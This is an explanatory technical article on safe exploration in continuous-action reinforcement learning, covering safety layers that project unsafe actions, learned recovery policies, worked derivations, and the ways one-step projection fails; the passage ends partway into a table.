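# Safety layers and learned recovery zones for safe exploration in continuous action spaces

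## Why exploration is dangerous when actions are continuous

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trying actions and observing the results. Safe exploration is the study of how the agent can do this without damaging itself or its surroundings. Safety matters a good deal for a robot arm, a helicopter or the cooling plant of a datacentre, but hardly at all in a video game, where losing a life does no real harm. The problem takes a particular form when the actions are continuous quantities such as forces, speeds or valve settings. Two remedies operate while the agent is still learning. A safety layer replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that passes a safety check, and a recovery system hands control to a second, learned policy when danger is likely.

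### The learning loop

At every time step, the agent receives a state s, such as the position and speed of a drone, and takes an action a. In a continuous action space, the action is a vector of real numbers, a = (a₁, …, aₘ), with one component for each thing the agent controls, and each component can take any value in its range. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward r, a number that scores that step. Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. García and Fernández (2014) distinguish reward from return in this way in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*.

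A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to a probability distribution over actions. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a particular policy from then on. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same construction with a safety cost in place of the reward. Many algorithms for continuous actions train two neural networks together, an actor (the policy) and a critic (a learned value function). Each update shifts the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. The critic makes the updates less noisy but usually adds some bias, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Below, "task policy" means the policy trained on the task reward.

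An actor that only repeats its current best guess never finds a better one, so training varies its actions. This is commonly done by adding Gaussian noise, which keeps most trials near the current guess but sends a few far from it. Early in training, even the current guess is poor because the network starts from random weights. García and Fernández give the example of helicopter hovering, where a strategy that occasionally picks a random action may crash the helicopter constantly. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes a less dramatic failure. If a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge tips the carton over, it learns nothing more until somebody wipes up the milk and puts in a new carton.

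### Why a penalty comes too late

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks a limit can improve the final policy, but it can't protect the system at the start of training, because the agent learns from the penalty only after a violation. One violation is rarely enough. The critic first learns that the crash itself is bad, then that the state just before it is bad, and so on backwards. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) note in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that the agent must break the constraints often enough for this effect to spread.

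Dalal and colleagues tested on four simulated tasks whether an agent could learn from near misses if it was penalised earlier, in a band in front of the limit. In two tasks the agent sets the velocity of a ball to follow a moving target, and in the other two it steers a spaceship between walls by firing its thrusters. They matched the penalty to the scale of the task reward (1 point for the ball, 1,000 for the spaceship), tried six band widths from 0.08 to 0.23 in a space about one unit across, and ran each setting with ten random seeds. At every width, a significant share of evaluation episodes ended in a violation. The best width differed between tasks with no visible pattern, and on the spaceship tasks the agent earned lower returns with the penalty than without it.

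Ending the episode at the first violation is a gentler form of the same idea, because the agent loses any reward it could still have earned. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a standard actor-critic algorithm this way on two simulated driving tasks. Its cumulative count of violations rose, then flattened as training converged, so the agent learned caution only by having collisions during training.

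### Why nobody can list the unsafe actions

When there are only a few actions, a second remedy is to rule out the bad ones before the agent chooses. A heater with five settings, for example, needs five checks per step. Dalal and colleagues mention the usual method, which is to train a classifier on logged data to predict which actions break a constraint, then remove those actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the result as a mask at the end of the policy network that leaves the agent free to choose among the remaining actions.

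Continuous actions are vectors of real numbers, so they can't be listed and checked one by one. Dividing each component into ten levels would make the list finite, but an arm with seven joints would still have ten million combinations to check at every step, and the coarse grid would lose the fine control that continuous actions are meant to provide. The network also outputs a single vector, or a distribution around one, instead of a score for each action, so a mask can't remove the unsafe options. Checking the proposed action is fairly easy with a good model. Finding an acceptable replacement when the check fails is harder, because there are infinitely many actions to choose from.

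Smoothness makes the search feasible. García and Fernández assume that similar actions in similar states tend to have similar effects, and Dalal and colleagues rely on much the same property in temperatures, pressures and distances. If a slightly smaller thrust leads to a slightly larger distance from the wall, a model can be used to estimate which way to move an unsafe action and roughly how far. This is harder for a gripper that either touches a glass or just misses it, because a small change in the action can abruptly change the outcome.

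### Four requirements that share the word "safe"

Wachi and colleagues count seven common formulations of agent safety, and four differences among them matter most for exploration. Below, c is a cost, F is the failure set (the states that count as violations), and d and δ are limits the designer picks.

| Requirement | In symbols | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Budget on expected cost | E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d | A disastrous episode, if enough other episodes are cheap |
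| Cap on the probability of violation | P(sₜ ∈ F for some t) ≤ δ | Failure in a fraction δ of episodes |
| Limit at every step | c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d at each t | Obeying the limit now in a way that makes it impossible to obey later |
| Categorical avoidance | P(sₜ ∉ F for all t) = 1 | No failure at any time |

A budget suits quantities that add up. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use before it reaches a charger must stay below what the battery holds. Collisions don't add up in this way, and a budget on them can look stricter than it is.

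Mestres and colleagues stress that a budget on the expected number of violating steps is not equivalent to a cap on the probability of any violation. The chance of at least one violation in an episode is never larger than the expected number of violating steps, so an undiscounted budget of 0.01 such steps per episode keeps the probability of failure at or below one in a hundred. A cap of 0.01 on that probability doesn't guarantee the same budget, because a policy that fails in one episode out of a hundred and then spends fifty steps in the failure set has an expected count of 0.5. The two measures coincide in the setting Thananjeyan and colleagues use, where the episode ends at the first violation and there is no discounting. Each episode then contains at most one violating step, so the expected count equals the probability.

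Dalal and colleagues set a limit at every step, requiring each safety signal, a measured quantity such as a temperature or a distance, to stay within its bound in every state the agent visits, both during and after training. A system that was certain to meet this limit at every step forever would also meet the categorical requirement of Oh and colleagues. In practice the two requirements differ, because a filter can check only the current step, and an action that passes may lead to a state where no action passes the next check.

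It also matters whether the safety requirement applies throughout training or only to the final policy. Most methods that optimise a policy under a cost budget aim for a final policy that respects the budget, and Mestres and colleagues observe that they generally don't guarantee this during training. When Oh and colleagues compared methods on two driving tasks, Constrained Policy Optimization, a well-known method of this kind, had the most violations on one task and the second most on the other, though it was meant to keep to a budget, not to avoid every violation. Mestres and colleagues propose an algorithm that, if the first policy is safe, keeps the constraint close to satisfied throughout training with high probability. But it bounds an average or a probability over episodes, so a single episode can still be unsafe, which may not be acceptable to someone with only one robot.

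### Doomed before anything has gone wrong

An action can break no constraint now and still steer the system to a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Suppose a car is driving toward a wall at speed 0.6 and can slow down by at most 1 unit of speed per unit of time. Braking as hard as it can, it needs a distance of 0.6² / (2 × 1) = 0.18 to stop. If the wall is 0.15 away, no policy can prevent a collision, and even with full braking the car will hit the wall at a speed of about 0.24. Yet the car isn't touching anything now, and every distance reading will stay within its limit for about the next third of a time unit.

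The failure set in this example contains only the states in which the car has run into the wall. It lies within a larger region that also includes every state from which a crash is unavoidable. The states outside that region form the safe set, from which some policy can avoid failure forever. If x is the car's distance from the wall and v is its speed towards it, the safe set is every state with x ≥ v²/2. Safety therefore depends on speed as well as position. At a distance of 0.15, the car is safe at speed 0.5 but can't avoid hitting the wall at 0.6.

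A car that starts in this set can stay in it by braking fully. Under full braking, the distance x and the stopping distance v²/2 both shrink at rate v, so the gap between them stays constant until the car stops. A set is controlled-invariant (also written "control invariant") if, from each of its states, some control keeps the system inside for all future time. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe set as a controlled-invariant set that lies entirely outside the failure set. Many sets qualify, including the set of all parked cars, which is useless for driving. The largest is the useful one, and it determines which actions are safe, namely those after which the next state is certain to lie in the set. Well inside the set, the driver may do nearly anything for the moment, but on its edge only full braking is safe.

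Wang and colleagues compute the largest safe set for a more realistic car on a race track. The car's state has five components, so they have to draw the set as separate slices for different speeds. The car must also keep moving at 0.1 metres per second or more, so it can't stay safe by stopping, and the simple formula fails. Such computations soon become impractical as the number of state dimensions grows. Oh and colleagues put the limit for exact dynamic programming at six continuous state dimensions, while observations in the benchmark they use have more than forty. An agent that learns on a real machine will usually have to use an approximation of the safe set, or of the danger outside it.

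### Propose, check, correct or replace, execute

Safety layers and learned recovery zones both use a safety filter to check each action the task policy proposes. If the action passes, the system executes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter corrects or replaces it before execution. The task policy therefore has to learn when the executed action can differ from the one it proposed.

A safety layer sits behind the policy network and corrects its proposed actions. It uses a learned model of how each safety signal responds to the action over one time step. When the model predicts that a signal will cross its limit, the layer projects the proposed action onto the nearest action that satisfies the modelled limits.

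A recovery system replaces proposed actions that are too risky. A safety critic is trained to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation if the agent takes the proposed action. When that estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, a recovery policy acts instead. Its action may be completely different from the proposed one, because it is chosen only to lower the risk.

Wang and colleagues compare the two styles of intervention for filters that start from a valid certificate of safety. Switching to a fallback at the edge of the safe set restricts the task policy least in principle, but control can switch rapidly between the two if the task policy keeps driving towards that edge. Choosing the closest safe action gives smoother corrections. How far this applies to learned filters depends on how good the learned check is, and training that check requires data about danger. Dalal and colleagues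 train their model beforehand on episodes of random actions, which stop when a limit is crossed. Thananjeyan and colleagues start from offline data that contains examples of violations, which people can collect under supervision. Both methods therefore move some of the harm that learning from a penalty would require to an earlier stage, which is hopefully better controlled.

Dalal and colleagues describe an ordinary industrial practice in which an efficient controller runs the plant and a conservative one takes over when a warning is raised. García and Fernández applied this old idea to reinforcement learning with continuous actions. Their algorithm stores states the agent has experienced, together with the action to take in each, and treats a new state as risky if it is further than a set distance from all of them. In a risky state, a baseline controller that its designers trust to be safe,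 though far from optimal, takes over until the agent is back within that distance of a stored state. Elsewhere the agent explores by adding noise to the stored actions, and the width of the noise determines how much risk it takes. They tested the algorithm on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and managing a simulated business.

This scheme measures risk by unfamiliarity, so the agent gives up control in unknown states even when they are harmless. It also needs a competent controller before learning begins. Thananjeyan and colleagues cite work by Richter and others that replaced unfamiliarity with a learned probability of violation, but still used a hand-designed safety controller when that probability was high. In Recovery RL, the controller that takes over is also learned.

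## Building a safety layer that projects unsafe actions

To find the smallest correction, a safety layer needs an estimate of what a slightly different action would do. Dalal and colleagues build their layer before training the policy on the task. They choose the safety signals and a limit for each, record how single actions change those signals, fit a small model to the data, and add a correction formula after the policy network.

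### Choosing signals, limits and margins

Temperatures and pressures in a datacentre can serve directly as safety signals because each must stay below a limit. The distance to an obstacle must stay above a limit, so the signal is the negative of that distance, which must stay below one. Let c̄ᵢ(s) be the value of signal i in state s, and Cᵢ its limit. With K signals, the agent must satisfy c̄ᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ for every i from 1 to K in every state it visits.

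The layer's limit is usually stricter than the real one. A moving object can't stop at once, so the designer leaves a margin in which the layer can start to turn it around. Dalal and colleagues point out that a datacentre operator can do the same with heat by setting the layer's temperature cap below the datacentre's own.

The layer predicts only one step ahead, so it depends on the system responding quickly to corrections. Dalal and colleagues concede that keeping the system safe may be intractable in an arbitrary problem, where an action can have consequences much later. They restrict themselves to systems in which adjusting the action over one step, or a few, is enough to keep a signal in bounds. They argue that heat flow, pumped water and vehicles pushed by forces all qualify if the safety margin is reasonable, though this becomes doubtful once momentum is large compared with the margin.

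### Fitting a linear model of each signal

A full model of the system would predict the whole next state. The layer needs much less, only how far each signal moves in response to the action. The model is

c̄ᵢ(s′) ≈ c̄ᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)·a

where s′ is the next state and gᵢ(s) is a vector with one number for each component of the action. In words, the next signal is the current signal plus g(s)·a. A neural network takes the state and outputs gᵢ(s), and each number in that vector is a sensitivity. If g = (0.2, 0.1), raising the first component of the action by 0.1 raises the predicted signal by 0.02.

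The model is linear in the action but not in the state. For example, the network can learn that how much a forward push shortens the distance to a wall depends on which way the robot is facing. In any one state, doubling the action doubles the predicted change, and the predicted change is zero when the action is zero. This is correct for a ball whose velocity the agent sets directly, but not for a spaceship, which keeps drifting when its engines are off.

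The training data are triples (s, a, s′), each recording a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. Dalal and colleagues collected them from 1,000 episodes of uniformly random actions per task, each starting in a random place and ending at a time limit or at the first violation. They then chose the network's weights wᵢ to minimise the squared prediction error over the whole log D:

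Σ over (s, a, s′) in D of ( c̄ᵢ(s′) − [c̄ᵢ(s) + g(s; wᵢ)·a] )²

This is ordinary regression on one-step changes, and each triple is a separate training example, so the policy that produced the data need not be known. This is useful in practice because methods that judge a new policy's long-run safety from old logs generally need a mathematical description of the policy behind those logs. Dalal and colleagues observe that such a description rarely exists for a plant run by people or by complicated software. Refitting the model during reinforcement learning did not help in their experiments.

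### Deriving the smallest correction

Let μ be the action the policy network proposes in state s. The layer looks for the action a that solves

minimise ½‖a − μ‖², subject to c̄ᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)·a ≤ Cᵢ for every i

The safety layer minimises half the squared distance from the proposed action μ (the half simplifies the algebra). Because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, this is a quadratic program. Each constraint allows only the actions on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line if the action has two components and a plane if it has three. If μ is on the allowed side of every boundary, the solution is μ. If it lies beyond a single boundary, the nearest allowed action is at the foot of the perpendicular from μ to that boundary.

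With one constraint, a few lines of algebra locate that point. Introduce a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which acts as a price on exceeding the limit, and form the Lagrangian

L(a, λ) = ½‖a − μ‖² + λ( c̄(s) + g·a − C )

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for an optimum under inequality constraints, require two things of the solution a*. The gradient of L with respect to a must vanish, which gives a* − μ + λg = 0, or

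a* = μ − λg

So the correction always runs along g, the direction in which the signal is most sensitive. The other requirement is λ( c̄(s) + g·a* − C ) = 0. Either λ is zero and the action stays as it was, or the predicted signal lands exactly on the limit. In the latter case, substituting μ − λg for a* gives c̄(s) + g·μ − λ(g·g) = C, and solving for λ gives the predicted overshoot divided by the squared length of g. A negative result means that the proposed action was already acceptable, so the formula replaces it with zero:

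λ = max( 0, ( c̄(s) + g·μ − C ) / (g·g) )

Because the program is convex, this solution is the global optimum. Dalal and colleagues note that it takes three lines of code and adds negligible computation. It is also differentiable almost everywhere, so an algorithm can send gradients through the layer to train the task policy.

Suppose a signal is at 0.85, its limit is 0.9, and the network outputs g = (0.2, 0.1). The task policy proposes the action (0.6, 0.4). The predicted change is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the predicted signal is 1.01, which is 0.11 over the limit. The squared length of g is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, so λ = 0.11 / 0.05 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.2, 0.1) = (0.44, 0.22) from the proposed action gives the executed action, (0.16, 0.18). The predicted signal is then 0.85 + 0.032 + 0.018 = 0.9, which equals the limit.

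The correction moves the action by about 0.492. Reducing only the first component, to give (0.05, 0.4), would also reach the limit but would move the action by 0.55. Shrinking both components in proportion, to about (0.19, 0.13), would move it by 0.496, slightly more than the correction does.

If the signal is already in the margin, the layer outputs a corrective action even when the task policy's proposed action is zero. With a reading of 0.95 and a proposed action of (0, 0), the overshoot is 0.05, λ is 1, and the executed action is (−0.2, −0.1), which the model predicts will bring the signal back to 0.9 in one step.

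This program does not include reward. When a car approaches a parked lorry, the nearest acceptable action may be to brake just enough, even if steering round the lorry would earn more reward. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) say that methods that correct actions sometimes earn lower returns partly because the correction makes an action feasible but not necessarily optimal.

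### One active constraint at a time

With several signals, the solution could lie where two or more boundaries meet, and the formula for a single boundary would not find it. Dalal and colleagues therefore assume that at most one constraint is active (has a positive multiplier) at the solution. They compute λᵢ for each signal separately, take the largest, and correct the action for that signal alone. They consider the assumption reasonable for an agent avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is the closest, and they report no trouble near corners in their tasks.

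This assumption is not quite enough to make the formula correct. Suppose the action has a single component, and the proposed action would exceed a temperature limit by 0.5, with g = 1, and a pressure limit by 0.03, with g = 0.1. Lowering the action by 0.5 satisfies both limits and leaves only the temperature limit active, as the assumption requires. But the multipliers are 0.5 for temperature and 3 for pressure. The formula uses the largest, so it corrects for pressure, lowering the action by only 0.3 and leaving the temperature 0.2 too high. This can't happen if the proposed action breaks only one modelled limit, or if all the vectors gᵢ have the same length, as they roughly do for distances to similar walls.

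There are ways around the assumption. If no more than m constraints can be active together, a program can try every combination of m constraints and keep the best feasible answer. A box with six faces has 20 combinations of three, which is manageable, but the number grows quickly. A program can also model the smallest of several distances as one signal. Dalal and colleagues tried this with two constraints in their simplest task and got similar results, but they left merging more than a few signals to later work.

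### When a better fit makes a worse layer

Dalal and colleagues found that lowering the error of the regression behind the layer does not necessarily make the layer safer. In one variant, they generated the data by drawing a single random action per episode and holding it until the end. The fitted model predicted the signals more accurately than a model trained on fresh random actions at every step, but the layer built on it performed worse. They concluded that how exploratory the data is matters more than the model's fit.

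The worked example suggests why. Suppose the log contains only the action (0.6, 0.4) in a certain state. The regression can learn that g·a equals 0.16 there, but not the separate effect of each component. The true vector (0.2, 0.1) gives 0.16, and so does (0, 0.4). A layer using the second vector would reduce only the second component, executing (0.6, 0.125). The predicted signal would be 0.9, but the real one would be about 0.98. Measuring the regression error on actions like those in the log can't reveal the mistake, because the layer uses the model to judge actions that the log doesn't contain.

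Routine operating logs are therefore less useful than they look, because a careful controller that takes much the same action whenever it is in the same state produces this kind of data. The random actions in the 2018 experiments avoid the problem, but someone would have to approve taking them on a real machine.

### Why not a more general network

A network that takes the state and the action together could represent curved responses that the linear model can't. Dalal and colleagues tried this first. Such a network predicts the signal for any given action but offers no formula for the nearest acceptable one, so they searched for it by gradient descent on

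½‖a − μ‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ max( 0, cᵢ(s, a) − Cᵢ )

where cᵢ(s, a) is the predicted signal and each λᵢ is now a fixed penalty weight.

The search turned unsafe actions into safe ones, but they judged it inferior to the linear model. It has to run every time the policy chooses an action, which takes a lot of computation and is awkward to build into the network. A signal may respond far more strongly to one component of the action than to another, so the entries of the gradient can differ by orders of magnitude. This made the search unstable and slow unless they chose the step size carefully. The problem is also no longer convex, so the search may stop at a local minimum. The designer has to tune K penalty weights, and if one of them is too small, the minimum can lie at an action that still breaks the limit. The linear model avoids these problems, but it is wrong wherever the response curves sharply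 within the range of the correction.

### OptLayer and constraints written by hand

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, had already followed a policy network with an optimization step that finds the nearest safe action. They wrote the constraints by hand from what they knew about their robot, a UR5 industrial arm with six joints. Each action is a change in the six joint angles, so the angle limits apply to the current angles plus the change, and the speed limits apply to the change divided by the length of the time step. Torque limits are harder to write because they depend on the arm's mass distribution and on the forces from its motion and gravity, but they too are linear in the action once the state is known.

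For collisions, they limited how fast the arm may approach an object:

ḋ ≥ −ξ (d − d_m) / (d_M − d_m)

Here d is the distance, ḋ is its rate of change, and ξ is the fastest approach allowed at the outer distance d_M, where the rule switches on. The permitted approach speed falls linearly from ξ at d_M to zero at the inner distance d_m. If the arm is closer than d_m, it has to move away. This builds in some anticipation, although the rule still checks only a single step.

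Pham and colleagues imposed 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints. Many of these can be active at once, so a formula that handles only one would not work. They used an interior-point method, which approaches the solution by solving a series of linear systems. It typically converged in about five iterations, but they fixed the number of iterations at ten so that they could solve many problems in parallel. In simulation, the method added 4 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 60.

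The arm first trained in simulation for 7,000 episodes with Trust-Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update may change the policy. Without the layer, the arm learned to reach its target but not to avoid the obstacle, while with the layer it never collided. When the algorithm learned only from the corrected actions, the arm failed to master the task. The fastest variant learned from the proposed actions, with reward deducted for how far each one broke the constraints, and then from the corrected actions at full reward. It reached an average reward of 700 after 3,250 episodes, compared with 5,350 without the layer. The real arm then trained for six hours on a simplified task, with a fixed target and a cake as the obstacle, and never touched the cake.

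Both systems solve a quadratic program but differ in where the constraints come from and how they find the solution. Dalal and colleagues object to the effort of designing constraints by hand and to the computation an iterative solver needs at every step. These two choices are independent, however. As they note, one could feed learned constraints to an iterative solver and drop the assumption about active constraints. Pham and colleagues got exact limits where their knowledge of the arm was exact, but they acknowledge that such limits are hard to write when the dynamics are uncertain or when a camera has to locate the obstacle. Learning a model removes the need to write the limits but requires data from trials.

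### The Ball and Spaceship tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested their layer in the four simulated tasks where penalties had failed to prevent violations. In Ball-1D, a ball must stay between 0 and 1 on a line, and in Ball-3D it must stay inside a cube with sides of length 1. A target jumps to a new random position every 2 seconds during a 30-second episode, and the agent sees its position with some noise. The agent sets the ball's velocity on every fourth time step. It earns at most 1 point per step, when the ball is on the target, and nothing once the ball is more than about 0.32 away. With a margin of 0.1, the layer is meant to keep each coordinate between 0.1 and 0.9.

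In the Spaceship tasks, the agent controls two thrusters, one for moving forward and backward and the other for moving left and right. Spaceship-Corridor takes place between two parallel walls 1 unit apart, and Spaceship-Arena inside a diamond of four walls. The agent earns 1,000 points for reaching a fixed target and nothing otherwise. An episode ends when the ship reaches the target, when its bow touches a wall, or after 15 seconds in the corridor and 45 in the arena. The margin is 0.05.

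The learning algorithm was Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single action instead of a probability distribution. A single layer of 10 neurons was enough for the safety model in every task, whereas the critic had two layers of 500 neurons each.

"Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces" compares DDPG alone, DDPG with the safety layer, and DDPG with a penalty near the walls, using whichever of six penalty bands worked best in each task. Each version ran with ten random seeds per task. None of the 40 runs with the safety layer had any violations, while the other two versions accumulated many.

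The layer also improved learning. In the Ball tasks, it produced the highest returns and by far the fastest convergence. DDPG alone reached a reasonable return in one dimension, but only its better seeds did so in three. Adding the penalty helped in both cases. In the Spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target. A crash ends the episode and the ship earns nothing before it reaches the target, so an untrained agent that keeps hitting walls almost never finds the reward. An agent that avoids the walls can wander until it reaches the target by chance and learn from that. Part of the gain therefore comes from ending the episode at a crash. The advantage could be smaller in tasks where rewards are frequent or the episode continues after a violation.

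Pham and colleagues had run into similar trouble with penalties on a simulated arm with two joints. With a penalty of 20 points per collision, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, because the best strategy was to rush to the target and risk a collision, which merely started a new episode. At 1,000 points, it stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 led to comparable rewards, but the larger one halved the collisions. Penalties can therefore work poorly outside the Ball and Spaceship tasks too, although a designer with time to tune them can get better results than the worst settings give.

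Dalal and colleagues describe their result as never violating constraints during training, but they plot only the violations in the evaluation episodes that accompanied training. The count also leaves out any violations in the random episodes before training. In videos of the corridor task, the ship turns red whenever the layer corrects it strongly. This happens less often as training proceeds, so the task policy gradually learned to avoid the walls by itself.

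### How simple the tasks were

These four tasks suit the method unusually well. The walls are flat and fixed, the agent always observes its distance from each of them, and the action has at most three components. In the Ball tasks, the change in position is close to velocity multiplied by time, so the ideal g is almost constant and the linear model is nearly exact. The target also stays between 0.2 and 0.8, well inside the region where the layer does not change the agent's actions, so the agent loses hardly any reward by avoiding the walls. A racing car or a robot working beside people, by contrast, often has to operate close to its limits.

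The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) later tested the layer with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another widely used learning algorithm, on a cart that has to balance a pole without leaving a permitted stretch of track. Over ten seeds, PPO with the layer violated the constraint less often than PPO with a penalty and converged just as fast. But the result depended on careful tuning, especially of the setting that determines how early the layer reacts to a near violation. The review classifies the layer as a method that encourages safety without guaranteeing it.

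The layer can need more data than the 2018 paper suggests. In *safe-control-gym* (2021), a set of benchmark simulations, PPO with the layer needed far more training examples to reduce its violations on the cart than two controllers that started from a physical model, even though that model had the wrong parameters. After training, all three satisfied the constraint about equally well. In a harder test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a path that went outside its permitted region. The layer reduced violations, but the agent had trouble balancing following the path against staying within bounds, while a model-based planner met the constraints.

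The linear model can be less accurate for robots with more complicated bodies. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with eight types of robot, compares the layer with a method that learns the safety cost directly, without assuming linearity. The linear version kept safety costs low on a drone with four control forces and on an arm with three joints. On the Ant, a four-legged robot driven by eight torques, the approximation became less accurate and safety costs rose significantly. Abrupt contact between the feet and the ground is a likely cause.

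*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) still uses the same projection formula, in this case to limit how a learned energy-like function may change over time, and adds a separate term for motion that occurs regardless of the action. *CALOS* (2026) applies a safety layer to quadrotors, with a 60-degree limit on roll and pitch. In 200 test flights that began much further off course than any in training, one version exceeded the limit, but only in the opening moments and for at most three steps in a row. A comparison method turned the vehicle completely upside down and kept it beyond the limit for up to 27 steps.

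## Where one-step projection fails and how to repair it

The closed-form projection did well on the Ball and Spaceship tasks because those tasks fit its assumptions. It corrects for a single safety limit, predicts one step ahead with a learned linear model, and ignores what the actuators can deliver. When one of these simplifications is wrong, the layer can execute an unsafe action even though it computed the projection correctly.

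### Two limits at once

Suppose one limit requires a₁ ≤ 0.2 and another requires −0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ ≤ 0. The task policy proposes (1, 0.6). This action satisfies the second limit, since −0.6 + 0.48 = −0.12, so the formula corrects for the first limit alone and executes (0.2, 0.6). Lowering a₁ raises the second expression to −0.12 + 0.48 = 0.36, which violates the second limit.

A second projection doesn't solve the problem, because projecting (0.2, 0.6) onto the second boundary gives (0.416, 0.312), which violates the first constraint. A quadratic program with both constraints returns (0.2, 0.15), the corner where both hold with equality. Both multipliers are positive there (about 1.14 and 0.56), so the assumption of one active constraint is false and the layer needs a solver that handles the constraints together. On a real system, this failure would appear as violations in corners or between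 two obstacles, on steps where the layer changed the action.

Corners, where two or more constraints are active at once, are normal when several agents share a space. If one agent is about to hit another, the second is also about to hit the first, so at least two constraints become active together. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) trained three simulated agents that each control their own acceleration and must not collide. Their safety layer corrects all three proposed actions jointly with a numerical solver. Over 8,000 training episodes, repeated with ten random seeds, the agents had no collisions under normal conditions.

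### Motion that continues when the action is zero

The linear model, c̄(s) + g(s)·a, predicts no change at a = 0, whatever the network has learned. But an object with position x and speed v keeps moving. After a time step Δt with acceleration a, its position is

x′ = x + vΔt + ½aΔt²

and the model has nothing to represent the middle term. This is a reading of the formula, not a fault that Dalal and colleagues report. They deal with inertia by leaving a margin.

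For example, an object might be at position 0.92, moving at speed 0.5 towards a wall at 1. The time step is 0.1, the layer's limit is 0.95, and the thrusters can accelerate the object by at most 1 in either direction. The position's sensitivity to the action is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. If the task policy proposes full thrust towards the wall, the model predicts a position of 0.925 and the layer leaves the action unchanged, but the object actually moves to 0.975.

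The repair is to let the network output one more number, b(s), for the change that happens regardless of the action:

c̄(s′) ≈ c̄(s) + b(s) + g(s)·a

The regression stays the same, and b(s) is added to the overshoot in the formula for λ. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) mentions an equivalent trick for a constant term, which is to give the action an extra component that always equals 1.

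### When no available action is good enough

Adding the missing term changes the constraint in the example to 0.92 + 0.05 + 0.005a ≤ 0.95, so a must be −4 or lower. The thrusters can only reach −1, which would leave the object at 0.965. No available action satisfies the constraint, so the program is infeasible. The better model reveals the problem too late to prevent a collision, because the object needs a distance of 0.5² / 2 = 0.125 to stop and has only 0.08. Even under full braking, it will hit the wall at a speed of 0.3.

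A margin works only up to a certain speed. The layer's limit of 0.95 leaves 0.05 before the wall, the same margin that Dalal and colleagues used for their spaceships. With a maximum deceleration of 1, an object moving at speed v can stop within that margin if v²/2 ≤ 0.05, so v can be at most √0.1, or about 0.32. This assumes full braking as soon as the object passes 0.95. If the layer reacts only at the first reading past 0.95, the object may already have travelled another 0.1v, and the maximum speed drops to about 0.23.

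Stopping from a speed of 0.5 would take a margin of 0.125. Margins of that size on both sides of a corridor one unit wide take up a quarter of the space. Since stopping distance grows with the square of speed, a fixed margin is too narrow for a fast object and wastes room around a slow one.

Lu and colleagues show that one-step projection can fail even with a perfect model, no noise and no bound on the actions. In their example, the first variable must not exceed 1. At each step it becomes half its old value plus the second variable, and the second variable becomes whatever the agent chooses. Starting from (½, 0), the agent chooses 1 and reaches (¼, 1), which is within the limit. At the next step, the first variable will be ⅛ + 1 = 9/8, whatever the agent does. An action affects the first variable only after two steps, so the variable's one-step sensitivity to the action is zero, and projection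 cannot change whether the next state meets the limit.

In their Unrolling Safety Layer, Zhang and colleagues replace the one-step signal with a learned estimate of the total discounted cost of future violations. If the estimate for a proposed action exceeds 0.1, the layer moves the action down the estimate's gradient in up to 20 steps, each changing any component by at most 0.05. They also train the task policy with a penalty on the same estimate, so the search starts near a good action. They acknowledge that the steps may not converge even to a local optimum. The layer needs no dynamics model in advance, but it needs a reliable estimate of long-run cost, which must be learned from experience that includes violations.

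### Slack variables

An infeasible program has no solution to return, so a layer that relies on one must do something else. A slack variable εᵢ ≥ 0 lets each limit give way at a price:

minimise ‖a − μ‖² + ρ Σᵢ εᵢ, subject to c̄ᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)·a ≤ Cᵢ + εᵢ

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues use this form because of a known result about exact penalties. If ρ is larger than every multiplier in the original program, the relaxed program has the same solution as the original whenever the original has one. Computing the multipliers is slow, so they set ρ to 1,000 by inspection.

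In the example with the wall, each unit of braking reduces the slack by 0.005. At ρ = 1,000, this lowers the slack penalty by 5, while moving the action away from the proposed one adds at most 4 per unit to the objective anywhere in the thrusters' range. The program therefore brakes fully, whatever the task policy proposes. At ρ = 100, each unit of braking lowers the penalty by only 0.5, and an object with zero proposed thrust would brake at a quarter of full strength. Even a seemingly large ρ can be far too small if the safety signal responds weakly to the action.

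Sheebaelhamd and colleagues found that slack made a large difference in two difficult tests. In the first, a random disturbance pushed the agents after every step, and in the second, episodes could begin in unsafe states. The strict constraints were infeasible at some point in 56.7% of episodes in the first test and 20.9% in the second, and at those moments the layer could not correct the proposed actions.

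| Collisions during training | No layer | Strict constraints | With slack |
|---|---|---|---|
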